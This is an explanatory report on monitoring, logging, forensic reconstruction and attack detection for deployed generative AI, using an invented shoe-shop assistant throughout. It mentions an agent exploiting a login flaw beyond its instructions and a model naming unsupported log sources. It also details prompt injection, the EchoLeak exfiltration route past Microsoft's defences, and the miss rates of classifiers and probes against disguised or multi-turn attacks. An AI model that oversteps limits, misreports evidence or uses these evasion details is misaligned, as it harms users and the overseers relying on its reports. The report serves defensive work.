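# Monitoring, error recovery and incident response for deployed generative AI systems

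## What can go wrong in a live generative AI system, and what operators are asked to do about it

Monitoring, error recovery and incident response are meant to keep a generative AI system working properly once people depend on it. The system includes a generative model and the instructions, documents, filters, tools and software around it. The operator is the organisation that runs the system and answers for its use. The provider, often a different company, builds or hosts the model. Most of the work falls to the operator, who has to notice problems, stop the harm, and then fix the system and correct whatever it has done.

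An online shoe shop that charges for returns might find its customer-service assistant promising free ones. Someone may have planted a false policy in the documents the assistant draws its answers from, or changed its standing instructions, maliciously or by mistake. The model may also have produced a confabulation, a false statement presented as fact (commonly called a "hallucination"), without anyone having changed anything. Customers see the same promise in each case, and the operator cannot yet tell which cause is responsible. A repair that works for one cause may do nothing for the others.

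### What NIST asks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this situation in one sentence of its voluntary Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), the volume on generative AI in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). In that sentence, labelled MS-2.6-005, NIST asks organisations to verify that a system's architecture can "monitor outputs and performance" and can "handle, recover from, and repair errors" when someone detects "security anomalies, threats and impacts".

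The sentence doesn't define its verbs, so an operator has to decide what they mean. For the shoe shop, monitoring would mean saving the assistant's answers and checking a sample against the written returns policy, in addition to the usual charts of response times. Handling the error means preventing further damage before the cause is known, for instance by sending every question about returns to a human. To recover, the shop has to start giving correct answers again and decide what to do about customers who already have a written promise. Repair means removing the cause of the false answer.

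Operators can easily restore a system without fixing the flaw that let an attacker in. The shop can restore yesterday's documents by noon and get good answers again, but the attacker can plant the same file through the same upload form at one o'clock.

The word "verify" is as important as the rest of the sentence. NIST placed the action among its measurements, under a heading that requires evidence that the system "can fail safely" and includes real-time monitoring and response times among the safety metrics. An operator that has never tested its rollback procedure (a way to restore an earlier version) has verified very little. For the response itself, NIST asks in other actions in the Profile for recovery plans that take account of suppliers, criteria for switching a system off, records of errors and near misses, and a review after each incident. NIST gives little detail on how to do any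 of this. The recovery of live systems may have received so little space because the working group that advised NIST concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before release and the disclosure of incidents.

NIST ties the action to three of the Profile's twelve risks. The first is information security, which includes attacks on a system's availability and on its data, code or weights. The second is information integrity, roughly the spread of content that does not separate fact from opinion or fiction. The third, confabulation, fits oddly with the action's wording, because the trigger sounds like a security alarm and a confabulation needs no attacker. NIST describes confabulation as "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". A language model predicts the next word or word fragment from statistical patterns in its training data. The resulting text is often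 true, but sometimes it fluently describes something false, such as a returns policy that does not exist.

An operator who read only the action's text could therefore build a response that starts when the security team raises an alert, and that response would miss the confabulated policy. The action is better read broadly, so that any serious departure from normal outputs starts the response and the operator looks for the cause afterwards. NIST's playbook for its general AI framework supports this reading. NIST's *Manage* includes a question for organisations about how the people in charge will deal with a change in accuracy, whether it comes from an adversary or from unrelated changes in the business.

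### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose a customer types, "Can I send these back for free?" The serving software, which passes data between the customer and the model, receives the message and may run it through a filter that looks for attacks or forbidden topics. It then fetches a few passages about returns from the retrieval index, the system's store of documents. It adds the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and anything the system has kept in memory from earlier conversations, and sends everything to the model as one long text. The model produces an answer piece by piece, and a second filter may check it before the customer reads it.

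In some systems the model can also call tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. A system whose model chooses and carries out actions this way is called an agent.

The model receives the operator's instructions and any retrieved documents as one long text, and it cannot reliably distinguish between them. In an attack called prompt injection, attackers exploit this weakness by placing their own instructions in the model's input, often inside a document or web page, so that the model follows them.

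| Part | How it can fail | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training) | Confabulation; effects of poisoned training data; different behaviour after an update | The provider, if it hosts the model. The operator can at most choose among the versions on offer. An operator that runs its own copy can replace or retrain it |
| System prompt | An intruder or a colleague edits it; two instructions conflict | The operator |
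| Retrieval index | Planted, outdated or missing documents | The operator |
| Memory | A false or hostile entry from one conversation resurfaces in later ones | Whoever runs the store, usually the operator |
| Filters | They let an attack through, or block harmless customers | Each side changes its own |
| Tools | Permissions are too broad; credentials leak; an outside service returns hostile text | The operator sets the permissions; a third party may run the tool |
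| Serving software | Ordinary bugs and outages; one customer's data reaches another | The provider for the model's interface, the operator for its own application |

The shoe shop controls two of the three possible causes, the document and the instructions. It can delete the document or restore the old prompt within minutes of finding the fault. The third possible cause is the hosted model, which the shop cannot correct directly. It can only put the correct policy into the prompt, block answers that mention free returns, or switch to another model.

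Even a part of the system that an operator controls can be hard to switch off. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, gives examples in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), a collection of workshop abstracts. Responders may have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, rolling back a model version, and isolating a document store that other systems depend on. He adds that the specialists who know where a model version came from "may never have participated in an incident response before". He advises listing the models, training data, document stores and tool chains before an incident occurs.

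### Two classes of incident

Saul was speaking at a workshop on AI incident management that NIST held in May 2026. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies adopted that autumn in place of "AI".) In the opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed sorting incidents into two classes.

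One class of problem is attacks that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, a system connected to it, or the information they hold. These include prompt injection, model theft, data poisoning and the compromise of a supplier. NIST already has a vocabulary for such attacks and is extending it to agents in a draft taxonomy (NIST, 2026), which is open for comment until 18 December.

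The other class covers misuse and malfunction, where the system's development, use or failure causes harm. Misuse includes a criminal getting a model's help with a weapon, or a state running a hacking campaign through several accounts at one provider. The malfunctions Raunak and Cihon list include hallucinations, answers that encourage a user's delusions, and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

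Under the working definitions, an attack counts as an incident as soon as it puts the system in imminent jeopardy, but a malfunction counts only once it has caused harm. A planted document would therefore be an incident even if no customer had triggered it yet, while an invented policy that staff caught in time would not. NIST intends to update its existing security incident guidance to deal with attacks, and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The new recommendations would focus on harm to national security and public safety, so they would probably offer little help to a shop whose assistant invents a returns policy.

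Raunak and Cihon define the classes so that they don't overlap, limiting the second to harm "aside from compromise of security properties", but a real event can fit both. Suppose an agent checking stock with a supplier meets a login page and gets past it by exploiting a flaw that nobody told it to exploit. The agent's operator would call this a malfunction, while the supplier would call it a break-in. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document by NIST, the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covers this overlap. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. They distinguish the two kinds of incident by the AI's role, since a control incident starts with the AI system, while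 a cybersecurity incident is something done to a system or its data. An agent that breaks its operator's limits can also cause a cybersecurity incident at another company.

The agent might instead get past the same login page because an attacker hid an instruction in an email that it read. NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, so the injection does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The agent's behaviour and the damage to the supplier may be the same in both cases, but the label depends on the cause, which the operator does not know in the first hours.

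Misuse also blurs the line between security incidents and other failures. Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, argued in his workshop slides *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) that misuse becomes a security incident wherever guardrails exist, because anyone who gets a hosted model to serve a request it is supposed to refuse has got past a control. Although the public saw a bot misbehaving, he also treats as a security matter the case of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016 after users goaded it.

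The classes are useful for deciding who should write guidance and, later, who must be told about an event. They are a poor basis for the first decision in an emergency. The shoe shop should stop the false promises in the same way whatever the incident's class.

### The stages of response

For an operator, an incident is an event that has harmed or is about to harm the system, its data or other people, and that needs a response. The operator prepares, detects the problem, contains it (stops further harm), removes the cause, restores normal service and learns from what happened. Security teams have worked this way for decades, though the names and groupings of the steps vary. In the draft of its current general guide, NIST (2024) kept detection, response and recovery in the cycle itself and moved preparation into everyday risk management. NIST (2025) finalized that edition in April 2025.

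In this order, containment comes before anyone understands the cause. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, warned at the workshop that understanding an AI system's failure can take weeks. It wants every AI system to have a short-term containment plan before deployment, covering what to do with the system until the failure is understood.

### What differs from ordinary software

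Saul thinks AI incidents call for the same planning cycle, applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. Another speaker, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity, agreed that the classical cycle still holds but argued that agents create a gap in each phase. For example, responders used to contain an incident by cutting off a segment of the network, but with an agent they have to limit what it has authority to do. Neither abstract gives figures, and both men work for companies that sell services in this area. Still, the technical differences behind their argument are real, and some already affect a plain chatbot.

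The same input can produce different outputs because the model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text at each step, and the serving software usually picks among them partly at random. NIST, NSA and CISA say that this nondeterminism, together with agents' capacity for autonomous action, takes agent incidents beyond what established security practice covers.

Suppose the shop's assistant gives the false answer to one in fifty of the customers who ask about returns. If the tries are independent, an engineer who asks the question ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 150 tries to bring that chance below 5%. Ten good answers in a row after a repair are therefore almost no evidence that it worked. Investigation is also harder, because rerunning a customer's question may not reproduce the bad answer. Lambros warns that forensics "collapse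 without a reproducibility envelope captured before the incident", by which he means the stored conditions needed to run the case again.

A fault in a model's weights cannot be fixed by patching a line of code. When a conventional returns system quotes the wrong fee, a programmer finds the faulty code or database entry, corrects it and tests the correction. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and the shop's programmer cannot find and correct a sentence about returns among them. When the model confabulates, there may be no distinct defect to find, because it always produces likely-sounding continuations and some of them are false. Further training can change the behaviour, but it can change other behaviour too. The Profile therefore includes separate actions for organisations to check that such fine-tuning has not weakened safety and security controls, and to reassess the model's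 risks afterwards.

A service can be fully available while its answers are wrong. Conventional monitoring looks for crashes, error codes, slow responses and overloaded machines, and a false promise of free returns causes none of these. Saul lists "silent drift in model behavior" among the failures that may not set off conventional alerts. In the shoe shop example, every chart on the dashboard could look normal on Tuesday, and customers might even be rating the assistant more highly than usual. The first person to notice the problem could well be the clerk who processes the refunds.

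## What to record, and how to reconstruct an incident from the records

When the refunds clerk reports that customers keep quoting a free-returns policy, the shop's engineers can only work with what the system has already stored, and they cannot go back and save the passages that the model read on Tuesday morning. Detecting an unusual day also requires records of ordinary days for comparison. To repair the damage, the shop must know which document or prompt to replace and which customers to write to.

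Operators often lack the records they need to reconstruct an incident. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "ephemeral, often unlogged" in his abstract for NIST's incident workshop.

### What a record should contain

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, gives a detailed list of what to record. One table covers ten kinds of telemetry, the data that a running system records about its own inputs, outputs and actions, and matches each with the threats it can help detect. Another lists twelve fields for individual events. Most of these fields appear below, with invented values for one request to the shoe shop's assistant.

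| Field | Value in the record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tuesday, 10:42:07 | Which uploads, edits and updates came before the answer |
| Identity | Customer account 48213 | Who asked, and whom the shop may have to contact |
| Prompt | "Can I send these back for free?" | Whether the customer was trying to manipulate the assistant |
| Output | "Yes, returns are free for 60 days." | What the shop has promised, and whether private data leaked |
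| Model version | The provider's dated version name | Whether an update or an unauthorised swap came first |
| System prompt version | 31 | Whether somebody had edited the standing instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Returns FAQ, version 7; Delivery times, version 12 | Which texts the model received, including planted ones |
| Tool calls | Order lookup, order 90155 | What the system did besides answering |
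| Token counts (word fragments read and written) | 1,912 in, 11 out | Whether somebody is copying data in bulk or trying to exhaust the service |
| Session identifier | 7f03 | Which other requests and log entries belong to the same conversation |

The remaining fields on CoSAI's list are response time, the model's confidence and measures of drift (change in inputs or outputs over time). CoSAI puts the system prompt version in a separate list of baseline telemetry, not among the twelve fields in its table. An engineer who copied only the table would miss it, and the shop could not then rule out an edited prompt.

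The shop should record a version number or a fingerprint for each retrieved document as well as its file name, because the name stays the same if an attacker edits the returns FAQ in place. A fingerprint is a short code that is computed from the text and changes when the text does. The shop should also keep the old versions.

Storage is a weak reason to leave the text out of a chatbot's records. Two thousand tokens of English take up about 8 kilobytes, so 10,000 requests of that size a day produce 80 megabytes, or 29 gigabytes a year. An agent can need much more storage. If it resends 100,000 tokens at each of fifty steps, a single task produces about 20 megabytes, and its operator would do better to store each document once and refer to it by fingerprint.

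### Tracing one false answer

The clerk has the customer's order number, and an engineer uses it to find the record above. She then searches everything the model received for the promise. Neither the stored copy of system prompt 31 nor the delivery document mentions return fees. However, version 7 of the returns FAQ contains the sentence "Returns are free for 60 days", whereas under version 6 customers had to pay for postage. The model repeated the claim in version 7. If none of these texts had contained the sentence, confabulation would have been the main suspected cause.

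The assistant's record identifies the document but not where it came from, so the engineer checks the document store's log. It shows that version 7 was uploaded on Monday at 16:20 through a form meant for suppliers. She now knows which file to remove and which upload form to close. To check whether the file caused the answer, she can run the question a few hundred times on a copy of the system with version 7, then do the same with version 6.

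Next she traces the incident forward. She searches for answers that drew on version 7 in every record since Monday at 16:20, not just those since the first complaint. Suppose she finds 1,140 customers. The assistant promised free returns to 900 of them, and the other 240 had asked about something else. She also searches the outputs for the same promise in conversations where the model never received version 7. This search could find another planted file, or an entry in the assistant's memory that will keep producing the promise after the FAQ is gone. She checks the tool calls for all these sessions to see whether the system has already paid any refunds.

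### When the log is thinner

This trace is easy because the shop recorded document versions. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a similar case with a less complete log. GPT-Researcher, an open-source assistant that writes research summaries, gave a user false information on one task but got others right. The analyst suspected a hallucination, doctored web pages or a poisoned file in the knowledge base. The log contained the task, the research plan, the addresses of the web pages and the requests to the model provider. According to the paper, this was enough to rule out the hallucination and the web pages. But the log did not include the function calls that loaded files, so the analyst could not tell which document to remove, out of possibly hundreds.

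The analyst then searched the source code and found 1,895 function calls that could have let in untrusted content. He used clues from the log to narrow these to 1,518, which would still take hours to check by hand. Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups these calls by the kind of source they read from. Analysts using it found the right call in all eight attack incidents tested, across five applications. But if the application never logged what that call loaded, the analyst cannot identify the poisoned file and can only tell the developers where to add a logging statement for next time. The tests covered only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, not agents in which the model decides what to do next.

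An operator who did not log the retrieved documents can still try to work out which of them caused a wrong answer. RAGForensics, a system that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts from the user's question and the wrong answer. It runs the search again and has a language model classify each of the top results as harmless or as a cause of that answer. It then removes the flagged texts and repeats the search, since an attacker may have planted others that now move up the ranking. It stops once it has collected as many harmless texts as the assistant is normally given. Zhang and colleagues report that this worked against three attacks on three datasets.

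But RAGForensics searches the document store as it is now. If the attacker put the old FAQ back overnight, the search would find nothing wrong and the shop might blame the model. With a logged trace, the investigator can use the method in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) to follow the wrong answer back to the retrieved passage and then to the exact characters. This would help if someone had slipped one false sentence into a long, otherwise correct policy.

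A log can look complete but lack the information needed to trace a value to its source. Some agents cite their inputs by labels such as "in-3", which are useful only to someone who knows which record each label refers to. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the logs of 64 cases from agents working in a simulated bank, and asked them which record the agent had cited for a value such as an account number. When the researchers withheld the table linking labels to records, the correct answer in 28 cases was that the evidence did not settle the question. One of the models, Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of those 28 cases, and in 22 of them it happened to be right.

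An operator who spot-checked Sonnet's answers against the full record would therefore have trusted the model too much. When the researchers supplied the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported. The table takes little space to store and contains no text from customers or documents. It proves only what the agent cited, not what influenced the model.

A language model used to read logs may also follow an attacker's instructions, because the log of a prompt injection contains them. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic tools and suggests running these tools in an isolated environment.

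### Why a replay may not reproduce the answer

The engineer might resend Tuesday's request with the same prompt, documents and model, and get a correct answer. Setting the temperature to zero switches off the random choice of words, but the output can still vary.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the same request can produce different answers. A server processes requests from several customers in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two next words are almost equally likely, this can change which one ranks first, and everything after it may then differ. The wording of Tuesday's answer may therefore depend partly on how many other customers were using the provider's server at 10:42,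 which the shop cannot record.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these variations across several models, batch sizes and types of processor. They were negligible for words with a probability close to 0 or 1, and significant for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Replays are therefore least reliable when an answer depends on words in this middle range, which may well be the case when only some customers receive a false answer.

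Exact repetition is possible but reduces throughput. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of a small model, Qwen3-8B, but lost about 61.5% of throughput. A different method, LLM-42, enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it. A company that rents its model cannot install either method on the provider's servers. The provider may also change the model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI offers customers a "system fingerprint" field to help track such changes.

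The shop should therefore store the raw output, before any filter alters it, along with the complete input, the sampling settings, the model version and any fingerprint. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds the random seed and the hardware and software configuration, which an operator can record if it runs its own model. Even with these records, the engineer may not be able to recreate Tuesday's answer, but she doesn't need to because the output is on file. Replays are still useful for estimating how often the fault occurs.

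Incidents involving agents are harder to reconstruct because agents' actions vary as well as their words. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) repeated identical actions under fixed conditions in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal assistant, and found different traces on the disk. The same request for a reminder might create a scheduled job or change a file of recurring tasks. They attribute the differences to random sampling, changes in the material the software assembles for the model, and outside services that reply differently each time.

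OpenClaw does not permanently store that assembled material, so an investigator has to reconstruct it from memory and configuration files that may have changed since. The investigator can't rely on the model's reasoning instead, because the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return only summaries of it, which may omit what shaped the answer.

### Copying the evidence before changing the system

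Responders can easily destroy evidence by accident. The version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert examined deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours when the program starts or when someone changes the logging settings. A responder who restarts a misbehaving agent or turns on more detailed logging may therefore delete the earlier logs. Responders can use those logs to check the agent's conversation transcript, since a tool call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript.

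An engineer at the shoe shop could make the same kind of mistake by deleting version 7 of the FAQ and rebuilding the index. That would stop the false promises, but it could also destroy the only copy of what the attacker wrote. CoSAI tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, including the state of the document index and the model weights, and to keep a chain of custody, a record of who has handled each piece of evidence. For assistants with memory, CoSAI's containment measures include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. These steps would erase a planted entry, so responders have to copy the memory and history first.

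Copying may take an hour, and the assistant could make fifty more promises in that time. To prevent this, the shop can first send all questions about returns to a human, which leaves the documents untouched, and then make its copies before it deletes anything. It cannot copy the weights of a hosted model, so it has to note the model's version and ask the provider to preserve its own records.

### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

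The engineer's search was quick partly because she had access to every log she needed. Practitioners struggle to get such access, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication also known as AI 800-4. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and on three online workshops held in April and May 2025, with 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts by theme.

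They divided monitoring into six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether its infrastructure provides consistent service. Human factors monitoring covers the system's quality and transparency for its users. The other three categories are security, compliance with laws and rules, and large-scale impacts on society. In the shoe shop, the false promise would be a functionality problem and the planted file a security problem, while the logs that connect them fall under operations. If separate teams handle these categories, somebody has to be able to search the records from all of them.

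Rao and colleagues list logs scattered across distributed infrastructure as an operational barrier. The shop's web application, document store, order system and hosted model may keep their logs on different machines, with different clocks and deletion dates. A session identifier can link these logs only if every component passes it on.

Participants lacked performance baselines for functionality, thresholds for acting on a deviation, and reliable sets of correct answers to check outputs against. The only barrier specific to security was the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system. Other security complaints, such as the lack of guidance on reporting incidents, applied to every category.

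Poor information sharing between companies also affects every category. A provider does not know how people use its model unless operators monitor that use and report it, and operators can see little of the model's internals. Privacy law and promises to business customers may stop either side from sharing activity logs. One participant asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" For the shoe shop, that may depend on whether its contract entitles it to the provider's logs.

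The publication lists difficulties but doesn't measure how often they cause an investigation to fail. The workshops took place in spring 2025, so some tools may have improved since.

### Privacy

Customers give a shop's AI assistant their addresses, and some explain the medical reason they need wider shoes. A full log collects all of this in one place, where a thief or a curious employee can read it. CoSAI wants operators to log the inputs and outputs of all interactions and to "implement privacy controls for prompt logging", but gives little detail on how. Rao and colleagues list privacy and security risks among the barriers to monitoring. They cite research on AI agents in which timestamps and activity details could identify a user even when the recorded identifier revealed nothing.

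These are good reasons not to keep everything forever. Operators can redact the logs, delete them sooner or restrict who may read them, but each measure makes incidents harder to investigate.

Redaction removes personal details before storage. The bank cases that Yun and colleagues studied depend on finding exactly the same value, often an account number, in two records. If software replaces every account number with the same blank, an investigator can no longer tell whether the money went to the account on the bill. The operator can instead replace each number with its own code wherever it appears. This preserves the match, but the operator then has to protect the key that links codes to numbers. Redaction may also delete part of an attack, such as instructions that someone typed into an address field.

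Keeping records for only a short time limits what a thief can steal, but it can also erase the evidence of an attack before the attack does any harm. Cai and colleagues point out that memory poisoning usually happens in one run of an application and the damage in another. If the shop deletes prompts after 30 days and a planted memory first causes trouble on day 45, the shop no longer has the request that planted it.

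Restricting access preserves the full record but slows the response, especially if the person who must approve a search is unavailable. It also does not protect against an intruder who has stolen an authorised employee's password.

CoSAI advises operators to set their retention goals when they design the system. The shop could keep the text of conversations for 30 days, and the times, account numbers, versions and document fingerprints for a year. If the clerk noticed the problem after two months, the engineer could still find the 1,140 customers whose answers drew on version 7 of the FAQ. But she could no longer tell which 900 of them had received the promise, so the shop would have to write to all 1,140.

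## Detecting attacks in prompts, outputs and tool calls

To stop an attack in progress, software has to judge a request while the customer is still waiting for an answer. Operators and providers place detectors at several points along the request's path. Each detector reads part of the exchange and returns a score, often between 0 and 1. If the score is above the operator's threshold, the system blocks the request, passes it to another check or alerts a person. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags.

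Most detectors with published results target jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak is a prompt, usually from the user, that gets a model to do something its provider has forbidden, such as helping with a weapon. A prompt injection usually comes from someone other than the user. The false policy in the shoe shop's documents, "Returns are free for 60 days", contains no instruction and nothing forbidden, so these detectors would probably miss it. The shop would need a different check on whether the assistant's answers are true.

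### Input classifiers

An input classifier, usually a language model, reads the prompt, and sometimes retrieved documents and tool results, and estimates the probability of an attack. Anthropic trained the one in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of allowed and harmful content. A separate classifier checked the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

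Most of the cost comes from running a second model, the classifier, on every prompt. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a classifier as capable as the model it protects could double the cost of the service. To limit the delay, the system can start the main model before the classifier finishes and withhold the answer until the classifier's score arrives.

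An input classifier tends to miss attacks that become recognisable only when the model starts to answer, or after several innocent-looking messages. Flagged documents also need a milder response than flagged prompts, because an agent may be unable to finish its task if a web page is blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such response in the company's programming agent. When a scan finds a likely injection in a file or web page, the system adds a warning to the text and passes it on. A false alarm then does little harm, but the attacker's words still reach the model.

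### Probes on the model's activations

A language model represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and returns a score. It adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the small 4B version of Gemma 3 as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion per token. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so the shoe shop, which rents its model, can use one only if the provider runs it.

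Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed. Attacks in very long prompts were the hardest to detect. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of them, because one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of code barely changes the average. The researchers instead averaged the scores over windows of ten tokens and took the highest average, which reduced the miss rate to 3%. The table compares this windowed probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

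| Input | Windowed probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless, wrongly flagged** | | |
| Ordinary short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate security conversations over several messages | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks, missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
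| Requests that turn harmful over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests combined with published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests that another model rewrote to hide their purpose | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither detector is better in every case, so Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade. The probe screens every case, and the system accepts its verdict when the score is clearly high or clearly low. The uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, go to the language model. The cascade had a lower overall error than the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped.

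*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a newer probe that scores an agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as the user's messages. The probe carries a running summary of the session from token to token. The researchers trained it on about a million labelled passages from agents' sessions and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7% of the harmful passages at the same setting.

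These figures probably describe the easier cases. A language model supplied the labels, and the researchers excluded from the test any passage that it could not clearly classify. On isolated requests instead of long sessions, the probe caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, and the language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed. On a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the same probe at the same threshold flagged only 0.56%, about a tenth of the rate on the main test. An operator therefore can't expect a published false positive rate to hold for its own customers.

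Alfano and colleagues also measured the delay, in a setup that withheld each piece of text until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's processors, the median wait for the first piece of text rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and output fell by 4.8%. Using a fifth processor just for the probe reduced the drop in output to 0.6%, but added the cost of that processor.

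### Output classifiers

An output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway. But it can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks on the original *Constitutional Classifiers* design that exploited this weakness. They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, and then worked on reducing the compute it needed.

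Paid attackers tested four successive systems that guarded against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious holes found | Compute, relative to the first row | Refusals in production |
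|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (rebuilt) | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the last system, a probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a classifier built from a small Claude model. The final score is a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's.

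The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is estimated from very few holes. If the last system had been no better than the first, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 holes in 198,000 attempts, and would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and the protected model also changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than the new architecture.

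### Checks on tool calls

An agent can do damage before anyone reads its final answer, so some systems check tool calls before they run. In Claude Code's auto mode, a language model classifier does this in place of the user, who would otherwise approve commands one at a time. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve a bad call. It also leaves out tool results, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A first stage gives a quick yes or no, and only the calls it flags go through a slower stage with step-by-step reasoning. Edits inside the project folder and tools that only read files skip the check.

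Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

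Later results look better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it and Anthropic strengthened it. In another test, 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code and may have cared less than usual about breaking it. Even so, people are a poor benchmark for this task, and their rate of catching dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty prompts.

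Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempted prompt injections succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against its latest models without auto mode, so this result provides very little evidence of how much the check helps.

### A prompt injection in an office assistant

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions for the assistant, and the employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents, follow the instructions, and put confidential data in a link in its answer. The employee's software would fetch that link automatically, which sent the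 data to the outsider.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions and restricted which outside addresses its software could contact. Researchers got past both defenses, evading the address restriction by sending the data through a Microsoft service on the permitted list. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. To control where data goes, an operator also has to consider what permitted services will do with it.

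### Signals in an agent's behaviour

An operator can also look for attacks without judging any text, by comparing what an agent does with what it normally does. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes several measures that an operator can compute from an agent's logs, including how often the agent acts outside its role and how susceptible it is to attacks that run up costs.

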